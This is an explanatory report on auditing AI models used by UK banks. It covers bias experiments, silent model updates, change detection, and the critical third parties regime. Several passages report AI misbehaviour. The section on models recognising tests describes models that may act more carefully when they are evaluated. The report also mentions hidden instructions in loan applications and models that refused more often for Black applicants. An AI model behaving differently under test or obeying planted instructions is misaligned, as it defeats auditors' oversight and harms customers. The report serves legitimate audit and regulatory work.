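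With real applicants, a gap between groups might also reflect differences in income or debt. Researchers who study hiring discrimination avoid this problem by sending employers CVs that are identical except for the name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same method, called a correspondence experiment, to audit AI models. The method suits models better than people, because a model can judge the same application twice without the first judgement affecting the second.

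Matching the applications also reduces the number needed for the test, since only pairs with different decisions provide information about a gap. If a tenth of the pairs get different decisions, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the five-point gap.

A statistical test can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. American regulators use a rough screen called the four-fifths rule, which flags selection rates below 80% of the most favoured group's. Approval rates of 65% for one group and 70% for another would pass, since the ratio is 93%, yet thousands of people a year could miss out on a loan because of the gap. Priest points out that smaller differences may still count under the rule.

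### Lending experiments since 2024

The best-known audit of this kind in lending is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and at what interest rate.

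The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced the chance of approval by the same amount. The approval gap was wider for applicants with low credit scores. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" closed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 percentage points.

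Lenders would rarely tell a model an applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues signaled race through names instead in a 2025 revision of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, and the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points for approval and 0.10 percentage points for interest rates. Detecting a 1.3-point approval gap among unmatched applicants would take nearly 9,000 people in each group, at an approval rate of about 90%.

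They also ran the version with stated race on seven other models, and two of the results are warnings for testers. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants, so a tester who discarded the missing answers would have missed a difference in treatment. Meta's Llama 3 models showed no clear racial gap in approvals because they approved almost everyone, which would have made them useless to a lender.

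A tester can guard against the second problem by checking that the model responds to facts that should matter. Priest edited complaints to add a documented bank error or to make the problem the customer's own fault, and all three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to those edits than to writing style. The gaps between styles, all within half a percentage point for money decisions, were therefore not small because the systems ignored what they read.

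These models are now several generations old. In 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran ran a broader experiment, sending 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency care to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. They found no difference in any of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. The audit of pain management similarly found no racial or sex disparity across 24 model configurations and 50 cases written by clinicians.

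Developers may have fixed the problem, at least for names in short prompts, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 invented profiles in each field, and a name is a weaker signal than a stated race. They also checked how small a gap their test could detect by adding artificial gaps to some of the rankings. The test measured a large gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A lender that reports no bias should also report a check like this.

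Researchers nearly published a racial gap that was mostly a testing error. Rewording the instructions seemed to open a gap of 0.32, but they then noticed that the two groups had been given different applications. Correcting this reduced the gap to 0.01. A bank's own analysts could easily make the same mistake and blame the model.

Fixes need testing as well. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before GPT-4o-mini decided it, the model's gaps fell by 94% between education levels and 87% between social classes. The same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another system. A bank therefore can't assume that a published fix, including the instruction "use no bias", will work in its own product.

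### The FCA's testing programmes

The FCA helps some firms to test AI before they rely on it. Its Supercharged Sandbox, launched with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, is for firms that are still experimenting, while AI Live Testing is for those closer to using a product with customers. Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing, provides technical help.

The first Live Testing group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. They looked at uses such as resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The FCA (2026) then chose eight firms for a second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. This group began testing in April and will finish by the end of the year. Its projects include payments made by AI agents, explanations of credit scores for consumers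 and the detection of money laundering. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds, is in both groups, so the programme covers 14 firms.

The FCA has published more about the programme than about its results. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) summarised 67 responses to its original proposal. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* notes that some respondents worried about how little they could learn about outside suppliers' models. The examples of good and poor practice from October 2026 drew partly on both programmes, and in November the FCA (2026) launched a collection of real-world examples of AI adoption. A full evaluation of Live Testing is due in the first quarter of 2027.

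That evaluation would be most useful to other firms if it gave numbers. A bank choosing a complaints assistant would learn more from "no wrong deadlines in 3,000 letters, with this model and these settings" than from advice to test thoroughly. Firms may not want their failures published, but the FCA could leave out their names.

A programme with 14 volunteers can produce good test methods, although it can't check the whole market and gives the FCA no power over developers. If several participants are working on complaints, for example, the FCA could ask them to agree on a definition of a harmful reply and a set of difficult letters. Smaller firms could then use both instead of inventing their own.

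### What the answers don't reveal

Casper and colleagues argue that even careful black-box audits aren't rigorous enough. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they must guess which ones will cause trouble. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. When the complaints assistant produces a holding reply, the bank can't tell whether the model declined to write the letter or one of the vendor's filters blocked it, though the vendor might be able to.

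An experiment by two Bank of England researchers, writing in a personal capacity, shows that a model can give fair answers and still be biased internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black one. A black-box audit would have passed the model on these results.

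Because the weights were public, Tripathy and Buckmann could also measure the average difference between the model's internal calculations for the two sets of names. They then added a multiple of that difference to the calculations for 32 approved applicants with white names. At some points in the model, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. The reverse change, which they expected to help refused applicants with Black names, had little effect. In a second model, Qwen 2.5, the effect was also lopsided, but in the other direction. The models evidently contained information about race that could affect a decision, even though it had no visible effect on their ordinary answers.

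How much this should worry a lender is debatable. Applicants cannot change the model's internal calculations, and the people in the test got equal treatment. But Tripathy and Buckmann also found that retraining a tiny part of the model could make it discriminate. A lender that adapts a model to its own data should repeat the fairness test afterwards, even if the original model passed.

Test results also apply only to the conditions tested. The rule of three assumes that future letters will resemble the tested ones. That assumption can fail in a recession, when more people write about debt, or when a fraudster keeps trying different wordings until one works. A lender could process 3,000 honest applications without a mistake and still approve the first one that contains a well-hidden instruction to the model. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods are unreliable at finding such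 inputs, whereas someone with access to the weights can search for them more efficiently.

### When a model recognises a test

A product may behave differently during a test. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when an emissions test was under way and cut pollution until it ended. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

Language models can notice a test even if no programmer has added such a feature. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what an earlier request had been for. When the request was an obvious bias test, with four identical applications side by side under different names, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also varied in quality, the models volunteered that answer only 2% of the time.

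Those figures depend on how the researchers asked. Given a list of possible purposes, the models classified 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but also 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. The experiment also doesn't show that recognising a test made the models behave better. They ranked otherwise identical applications equally whether the difference was race or a hobby, and the instructions allowed ties. Even so, a result from an obvious test deserves less trust, because the tester can't rule out that the model was more careful than usual.

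A bank can disguise its tests more easily than a researcher can. It can mix last year's complaints with today's, send them all through the same account in the same format, and keep the model's draft replies to the old ones from reaching customers. It should keep its tests private and replace some of them regularly. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

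### When outcomes are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box testing and treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. It argues that the tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. The last claim is too strong if the model can recognise a test, but it mostly holds for a bank that tests its live product on real letters.

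The disagreement with Casper and colleagues is partly about the purpose of an audit. An auditor who wants to know whether a general-purpose model could ever do something dangerous has to consider every possible use, and can't settle the question with a sample of answers. The FCA's question about the complaints assistant is much narrower. The inputs are letters to one bank, the harms are fairly easy to list, and the bank can correct most bad replies once it finds them. Good evidence about outcomes may be all the supervisor needs for such a use, as it is for a credit score.

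The case for relying on outside tests is weaker for an agent that can move customers' money, because a rare failure could lose a lot of money before anyone noticed. It is even weaker where attackers choose the inputs. A firm could add limits that don't depend on the model, such as a maximum payment or a second approval, or it could rely on a body with deeper access to the model.

A bank can also narrow the assistant's job until a test can cover it. If staff handle every complaint about debt, bereavement or self-harm, the assistant no longer has to be safe for letters that arrive only ten times a month. The rest are ordinary complaints about fees and lost cards, and the bank receives 3,000 of those in about three weeks.

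## Keeping track of a model that changes after approval

In March the bank tests its complaints assistant on 3,000 ordinary letters, finds no wrong deadlines and approves it. By the rule of three, the assistant probably gets the deadline wrong in fewer than 0.1% of such letters. In June the vendor moves the assistant to a newer model. The March test is good evidence about the old model, but the 0.1% estimate applies to the new one only if the two behave alike, which nobody has checked.

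### How a product changes without the bank

A new version is the most visible change to a model, but developers can make many other changes without renaming it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they happen. A developer can alter the model itself by training it further, or by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) so that it costs less to run. It can alter what surrounds the model, such as the system prompt, the safety filters or the amount of computation used for each answer. It can also send some requests to a different model. None of the nine developers studied discloses in its responses which route a request took.

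Some model names are aliases, which the developer can point at a new version at any time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A vendor using that name would have changed models repeatedly without editing its software.

Changing the hosting company can also change how the assistant behaves, even if the model stays the same. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so a vendor that moved from one to the other could change how the assistant handles letters about suicide.

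Other changes are accidents, and a developer can't give notice of them until it knows about them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored what the nine developers publish about changes. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document how a customer can stay on a chosen version, and two list the version each alias points to. Eight publish release notes, which cover launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. No developer publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service today is the one described in its system card. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The scores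 measure what developers disclose, not how carefully they manage changes.

Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the code.

### What notice developers give

Developers announce model retirements, but their terms differ a good deal. The table draws on the terms published by OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and Google.

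| Developer | Notice before retiring an ordinary model | Shorter notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | – |
| Google | Sets the date once the next stable version is out | 2 weeks for previews, and before the "latest" alias moves |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later, and gave no reason for the short notice. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5. Under Google's cloud terms as of May 2026, new customers lose access to a model a month before it retires, so a bank that starts a comparison late may be unable to use the old version.

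Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, the date is 9 November 2027, which gives a vendor nearly a year to plan. But Amazon's cloud service and one of Google's cloud services set their own dates for Claude models. Amazon planned to keep Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it, so the vendor has to know whose timetable applies.

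Developers release new versions much faster than they retire old ones. The community-run site endoflife.date gives release dates of 29 September 2026 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 November for GPT-6.2 Sol. A bank that began a three-month validation of the first on its release day would have been little more than halfway through when the second came out. But banks don't have to adopt every release. OpenAI will have offered GPT-5 for sixteen months when it shuts the model down on 11 December, and Anthropic offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 for fourteen. A bank that keeps each version until the developer retires it might have to switch about once a year.

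Developers send these notices to their own customers, in this case the vendor. The vendor may not tell the bank, and even if it does, it may spend the first month of a 60-day period rewriting its prompts, leaving the bank a month for testing. The contract should require the vendor to pass on a notice within days. It should also cover changes other than retirements, because developers' promises about those are weaker. Google, for example, says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

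### How many letters it takes to notice a decline

Assume that 95% of the old model's drafts were acceptable and the bank wants to know whether the new model has dropped to 92%. At 4,000 letters a month, that would mean 120 more bad drafts. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the bank needs this many letters for each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

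Marking 1,055 drafts at five minutes each takes 88 hours, or twice that if the bank hasn't already marked drafts from the old version.

The formula assumes that the two versions get different letters. If both answer the same letters, only those on which one version did better than the other count, as with the matched loan applications. Say the new version spoils 4% of letters that the old one got right and fixes 1% that the old one got wrong. The net fall is still three percentage points, but the versions differ on only 5% of letters, so the number needed is about:

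(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 435

The saving depends on how similar the versions are. If their mistakes fell on unrelated letters, they would differ on about 12% of letters, and the bank would again need more than 1,000.

A comparison like this needs drafts from both versions, and the old version will eventually become unavailable. The bank should therefore save the old drafts and their marks along with the letters. It should also keep its tests somewhere the developer doesn't control. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026 and pointed customers to a replacement.

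If the bank tests every week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the model never changes. A threshold of 0.1% reduces that chance to about 5% but requires slightly more than twice as many letters per test. A bank could reasonably run a small weekly test for gross failures and save the full comparison for when it has a reason to suspect a change.

### Detecting a change without marking anything

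Researchers have developed ways to find that reason with less effort. The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its first draft reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that could not do the arithmetic would therefore score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime".

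Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime to the test, and the reported fall in accuracy became 84% to 51%. The model's behaviour had clearly changed, but the original figures exaggerated how much ability it had lost. A bank would make the same mistake if it tested a new version only on complaints that deserved a refund, because a model that now recommended refunds for everyone would appear to have improved.

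OpenAI had announced that those two versions were different. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether an outsider could detect an unannounced difference. The tester sends about 25 prompts, ten times each, to both of the services being compared, then checks how closely the answers match, character by character, without grading them. If answers from the same service match each other noticeably better than they match the other service's, the two services are probably running different models or settings.

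In trials on models the researchers had altered themselves, the test typically detected the alteration about 77% of the time. They then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered through one company's interface) for four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says the researchers didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication.

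A change in a model's answers isn't necessarily a fault. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much an endpoint's answers had changed and how much its score on a coding test had changed.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that some services return for each possible next word. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes; of the companies they contacted, two declined to share details and two didn't reply. This hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the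 endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities.

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues detects changes to a model using only the start of its answers. With its randomness set to zero, a model usually begins its answer to a given input the same way. For a few inputs, though, two possible first words are almost tied, and either can appear. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

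This test won't run in its published form on Anthropic's newer models because they reject the setting that controls randomness. The bank can't run it on the complaints assistant either, because everything the bank sends passes through the vendor's prompt. The vendor could run it if its contract with the developer allows it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive uses broadly enough to discourage benchmarking.

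Gao and colleagues' test suits the bank better because it compares whole answers. The bank could send 25 old letters through the assistant ten times each and compare the 250 drafts with last month's. Some of the letters should mention suicide, because letters about overdraft fees would probably not reveal that the developer had tightened a separate safety filter. Sending "x" every hour would probably miss that change too.

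None of these methods can show that a model has stayed the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that some gave different answers from the official versions. It cautions, however, that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the real model. A bank that detects a change has reason to spend the 88 hours on marking.

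### Controls and what they cost

The simplest control is for the vendor to keep using the same version of the model. But the bank then keeps that version's faults, including any vulnerability to hidden instructions that the developer has reduced in later versions. The filters and routing around the model can also still change. About a quarter of the firms that answered the October survey's question on updates usually let them take effect automatically, even in high-materiality systems, so they can't test the updates first.

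Logs help the bank work out what happened. For each draft, the assistant can record the time, the model name the service reported and the version of the system prompt. The reported name is only as reliable as the company reporting it, but without these records nobody can match a rise in holding replies to a date. The bank can keep these details for years and delete the letters sooner, which limits the loss of customers' privacy.

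When the vendor changes models, it can send a small share of letters to the new version first. This limits the damage from an obvious fault but is a poor way to find a subtle one. If the share is 5%, or 200 letters a month, the bank would need more than five months to collect 1,055. It is better to have both versions draft a reply to every letter for a few weeks and send customers only the old version's drafts. That roughly doubles the model fees and works only while the developer still offers both versions.

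The bank can return to the previous version only until the developer retires it. After that, it has to fall back on staff. Switching the product off can also cause harm if other systems depend on it. Participants at a February 2026 meeting, whose minutes the Bank of England published, gave the example of a kill switch that stops an AI system and also blocks payments.

Incident reports are the control that firms are least able to use alone. A report of odd holding replies helps most if the vendor passes it on to the developer that changed the safeguard. The main downside for the bank is embarrassment, which may be why contracts should require reporting.

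### Changes approved in advance

A significant change to a medical device can require a fresh review by the regulator, which is slow for software that improves every few months. In 2022 the US Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to the FDA. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

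In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA expects a plan for modifying an AI device to have three parts: a description of the specific modifications; a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set beforehand; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. A modification must keep the device within its intended use, and one that fails its pass mark can't be released under the plan.

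This works well for a company that trains its own model to spot strokes on brain scans. The company can plan to retrain the model on scans from more hospitals and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one.

The vendor of the note-taking product would struggle to write such a plan for its diagnostic upgrade because it can't describe the modifications. The model's developer chooses them and may not reveal them even afterwards. The vendor could propose moving to the developer's next model if that model passes a fixed set of tests, much like those in NHS England's comparison of two Claude models. But the FDA asks for specific modifications, so it might not accept a modification that could contain almost anything.

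Even if the FDA accepted the plan, it would work only if the manufacturer could refuse a change. When a new version fails the tests, the manufacturer is supposed to keep the old one, but the developer may retire the old one in 60 days. The manufacturer would then have to find a third model, which is another change, get a new authorisation in a hurry, or withdraw the feature from hospitals that rely on it. If the developer altered a filter without changing the model's name, the manufacturer might not know there was anything to test.

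A manufacturer can avoid most of the work of tracking model changes by running its own copy of an open-weight model, which the developer cannot alter or withdraw. It then has to pay for computers and security staff, and accept a model that may be less capable. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A device maker may benefit more from signing a contract for that capacity before its product goes on sale than from having a change control plan.

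### Updates that reach many firms at once

Banks have no equivalent of the FDA's plan, and they complain mostly about timing. The AI Consortium, which brings the Bank of England and the FCA together with financial firms, technology companies and academics to discuss AI, has raised this issue several times. In October 2025, one of its workshops listed "contagion and disruption from model updates" among five main risks, according to minutes published by the Bank.

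In February 2026, members discussed how little control firms have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk. If thirty banks' assistants use the same model, an update could introduce the same fault in all of them at once, and every bank's fallback plan would have to work on the same day.

The Bank of England's minutes show that by June, members were recommending that firms test both the whole AI system and its separate parts, because a supplier can update one part without changing the others. They also distinguished sudden failures, such as an outage, from errors that build up gradually across firms and may become visible only when someone compares them. One suggestion was more standardised reporting of AI incidents. These are the members' opinions and, according to the minutes, should not be read as a sign of future policy.

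Comparing firms could take fairly little work. Each bank could run its own 25 letters through its own assistant every week and tell the regulator only whether the drafts had changed, and on what date. A change at one bank might be due to chance or a vendor's new prompt. If twenty banks with different vendors reported a change in the same week, the regulator would have good reason to question the developer whose model they all use.

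## Overseeing suppliers that a whole sector shares

Suppose a model update makes the complaints assistant give the wrong ombudsman deadline in 1% of letters, and each bank rereads 50 letters a week. Each week, a bank has about a 60% chance of finding no wrong deadlines. If it finds one, it will probably correct the letter and treat it as an isolated error. Thirty banks would together find about 15 a week, far too many to dismiss as isolated errors, but no single bank would see them all.

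Decisions about how far to rely on a model have the same weakness. Each bank can reasonably rate its assistant medium risk because its staff could write the letters if the model failed. A supervisor who reads thirty such files one at a time may accept them all without asking whether thirty banks could hire temporary staff in the same week. According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), some suppliers become so critical that no single firm can adequately monitor or manage the risks they pose to the financial system.

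### Outages, common errors and herding

An outage is the easiest shared failure to notice. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia took websites and apps offline around the world, and customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble using their accounts. Buying from several vendors doesn't protect a bank from such an outage if they all rent computers from the same cloud company.

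With a common error, the service keeps running but gives many firms the same wrong answer. If forty lenders use one model to summarise company accounts and it misreads a new accounting rule, they may all lend too much to the same companies. Their fallback plans don't help, because nobody knows the model has made a mistake.

Herding can happen even when the model has no fault. Funds whose AI agents run on the same model might interpret a piece of news the same way and sell the same shares. Each sale may be sensible, but together the sales push the price down, which gives other agents a reason to sell. This risk existed before language models did. In August 2007, several American funds that traded by similar formulas lost heavily within a few days, probably because one fund's selling lowered the value of what the others held.

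The UK's critical third parties regime deals mainly with outages. It could cover some errors shared across firms, but it does little about herding, because firms using the same model can all sell at once even when the model works as its developer intended.

### How a supplier becomes a critical third party

Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier only if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

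The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA usually recommend candidates. They look first at how many firms use the supplier and how important those firms are, then at what would happen if the service failed. They also consider whether customers could switch suppliers in time, and whether the supplier has access to firms' money or data. A service that one bank considers vital may not qualify, because the test concerns the whole system.

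HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months to decide whether to designate a supplier. The supplier usually gets three months to respond, and the Treasury then aims to decide within another three. It designates suppliers through regulations that Parliament doesn't have to approve, and it can reverse a designation later through a similar process.

The Treasury designates a legal entity, but apart from a general duty to be open with the regulators, the rules apply only to that entity's "systemic" services, the ones whose failure could threaten the financial system. A cloud company could therefore have strict duties for the storage it sells to banks and very few for the language model it sells them.

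### What the supplier has to do

A critical third party must manage risks in its own supply chain, protect its systems from attack, control changes and plan for customers who leave. It must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service and test whether it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis.

A designated supplier assesses its own compliance every year and sends the result to the regulators. It rehearses its incident response with a representative sample of its customers within twelve months of designation and every two years after that. The regulators review each supplier annually and write to it about the risks that concern them most.

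The supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators. Their definition of disruption, in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), covers outages, declines in a service's quality and services "not performing as intended". If regulators treated a model as a systemic service, a sudden rise in wrong answers could therefore be reportable, provided the disruption was serious. The regulators can also ask for data on near misses, which banks don't have to report.

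The regulators can also make rules for these suppliers, order a supplier in writing to do something or stop doing it, commission a skilled person's report, and demand information from other companies in the supplier's group. They can ask about a service that isn't systemic yet but could become so because firms are adopting it quickly. AI models fit that description fairly well.

If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms. Restrictions are hard to impose. A supplier becomes critical because banks can't easily do without it, so cutting it off could cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent.

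### Nine suppliers

The Treasury's first designations, of four suppliers, took effect on 13 July 2026, eighteen months after the rules did. It announced five more on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| Round | Supplier | Main business with financial firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Cloud computing |
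| November | BlackRock | Software for managing investments |
| November | Bloomberg | Market data and trading tools |
| November | Broadridge | Processing trades |
| November | Bottomline, Form3 | Payments technology |

The case for the first four rests on concentration. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on them for infrastructure. That figure covers organisations in general, so it doesn't measure how much banks depend on any of the four.

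None of the nine mainly develops general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train such models and rent out other developers' models, but the Treasury designated the companies that sell their cloud services. The UK Government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, calls them cloud providers and doesn't mention AI models. The Treasury tells each supplier privately which of its services count as systemic, so regulators could include a model sold through one of these clouds without the public knowing.

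If twenty banks' assistants changed in the same week, the regulators' powers would depend on who made the model. They could probably demand an explanation if the model were Google's, because Google's cloud company is a critical third party and the rest of the group is connected to it. They could question Microsoft about an OpenAI model it hosts, but OpenAI isn't part of Microsoft's group and could decline to answer.

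Designation also isn't a mark of approval. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, told the Treasury Committee that it "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services, as quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). A lending model that has treated one group of applicants unfairly since its launch has not suffered a disruption, so its supplier could pass every resilience test while the unfair treatment continued. The lender remains responsible for finding the unfair treatment.

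Similarly, BlackRock's designation may not prevent herding. Many financial institutions manage investments with its Aladdin platform. The regulators can now check whether Aladdin would survive a cyber attack, but its customers might still respond to the same risk figures by selling the same bonds.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026, six months before the first designations, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the committee called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and on the FCA to publish practical guidance for firms. It also wanted the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year, and couldn't understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use its new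 powers.

All three rejected the criticism (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). The FCA answered that its existing rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection covered firms' use of AI, and pointed to its sandboxes and live testing. The Treasury made a similar argument about existing rules and promised its first designation decisions within the year (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*).

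Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied for the Bank. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) listed the model risk principles, the survey of firms, the roundtables, the AI Consortium and work with foreign regulators. Most of these are ways of learning about AI, so the committee's label had some basis, but a regulator needs to learn what firms are doing before it can write sensible rules for them.

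Breeden also reported that the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's body for spotting risks to the whole system, had seen no evidence in April that firms were using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. But the committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". A designation process that takes about six months is slow if the risks grow that quickly.

The Treasury kept its promise on designations, although the committee had asked it to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies. The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October.

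The Bank's answer on stress tests was less direct. Breeden agreed that they were valuable, but didn't commit the Bank to testing what would happen if many firms lost the same model, which is the scenario most relevant to the complaints assistant. The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and adding AI scenarios to the sector's cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign authorities to simulate AI trading agents, to learn when they would herd, a risk that no individual bank can test for, and whether changing their goals would prevent it.

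An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published two cyber scenarios involving AI. In both, attackers use AI against financial firms, so neither scenario tests the firms' dependence on AI models they use themselves.

### A stress test for losing a model

Regulators could run a test in which a model used by thirty banks stops answering at nine o'clock on a Monday and stays unavailable for ten working days, both from its developer and through every cloud host. They can leave the cause unspecified, but they need to state whether the developer's other models still work, because many fallback plans assume that they will.

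Each bank first lists everything that has stopped, including products whose vendors use the model. Some banks won't know what has stopped, and the regulators should record that as a result of the test. The banks also estimate how long they would take to notice the failures, because the complaints assistant might appear to work while sending everyone the same holding reply.

Then the banks work out how much their staff could do without the model. A bank that gets 4,000 complaints a month receives about 200 each working day. If its staff can write only 80 letters a day without the assistant, the backlog grows by 120 a day and reaches 1,200 by the end of the outage. If the bank can handle 240 a day once the model returns, the backlog shrinks by 40 a day and takes another 30 working days to clear.

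This is a nuisance for customers, and sometimes worse, but it doesn't threaten the financial system. The test should therefore cover every use of the model at once. If the same model also helps screen payments for fraud, a bank has to choose between delaying payments and letting them through with fewer checks. A few large banks delaying payments on the same day could matter more than thirty banks sending letters late.

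The regulators would next combine the banks' answers. Suppose the lost model handled half of the sector's requests, and its rivals handled the other half and could take on 20% more requests than they do now. They could absorb only a fifth of the lost work, so most banks' plans to switch would fail. The rival developers would also have to decide whom to serve first, and without instructions they might favour their largest customers over the most urgent uses.

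A test like this needs limits set in advance, such as how long a bank may delay payments or leave complaints from vulnerable customers unread. Otherwise, a firm can describe almost any result as manageable.

The regulators should also run a version in which the model stays available but starts giving wrong answers. They could privately insert faulty drafts into the banks' test systems and measure how long each bank takes to notice the fault, report it and find the affected letters. Banks that did well in the outage might do badly here, because people take longer to notice a plausible mistake than a model that has stopped responding.

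Small firms would need help to take part in such tests, and a published list of which banks depend most on which model would help an attacker. The regulators could publish the combined results and give each bank its own results privately.

### The EU's nineteen suppliers

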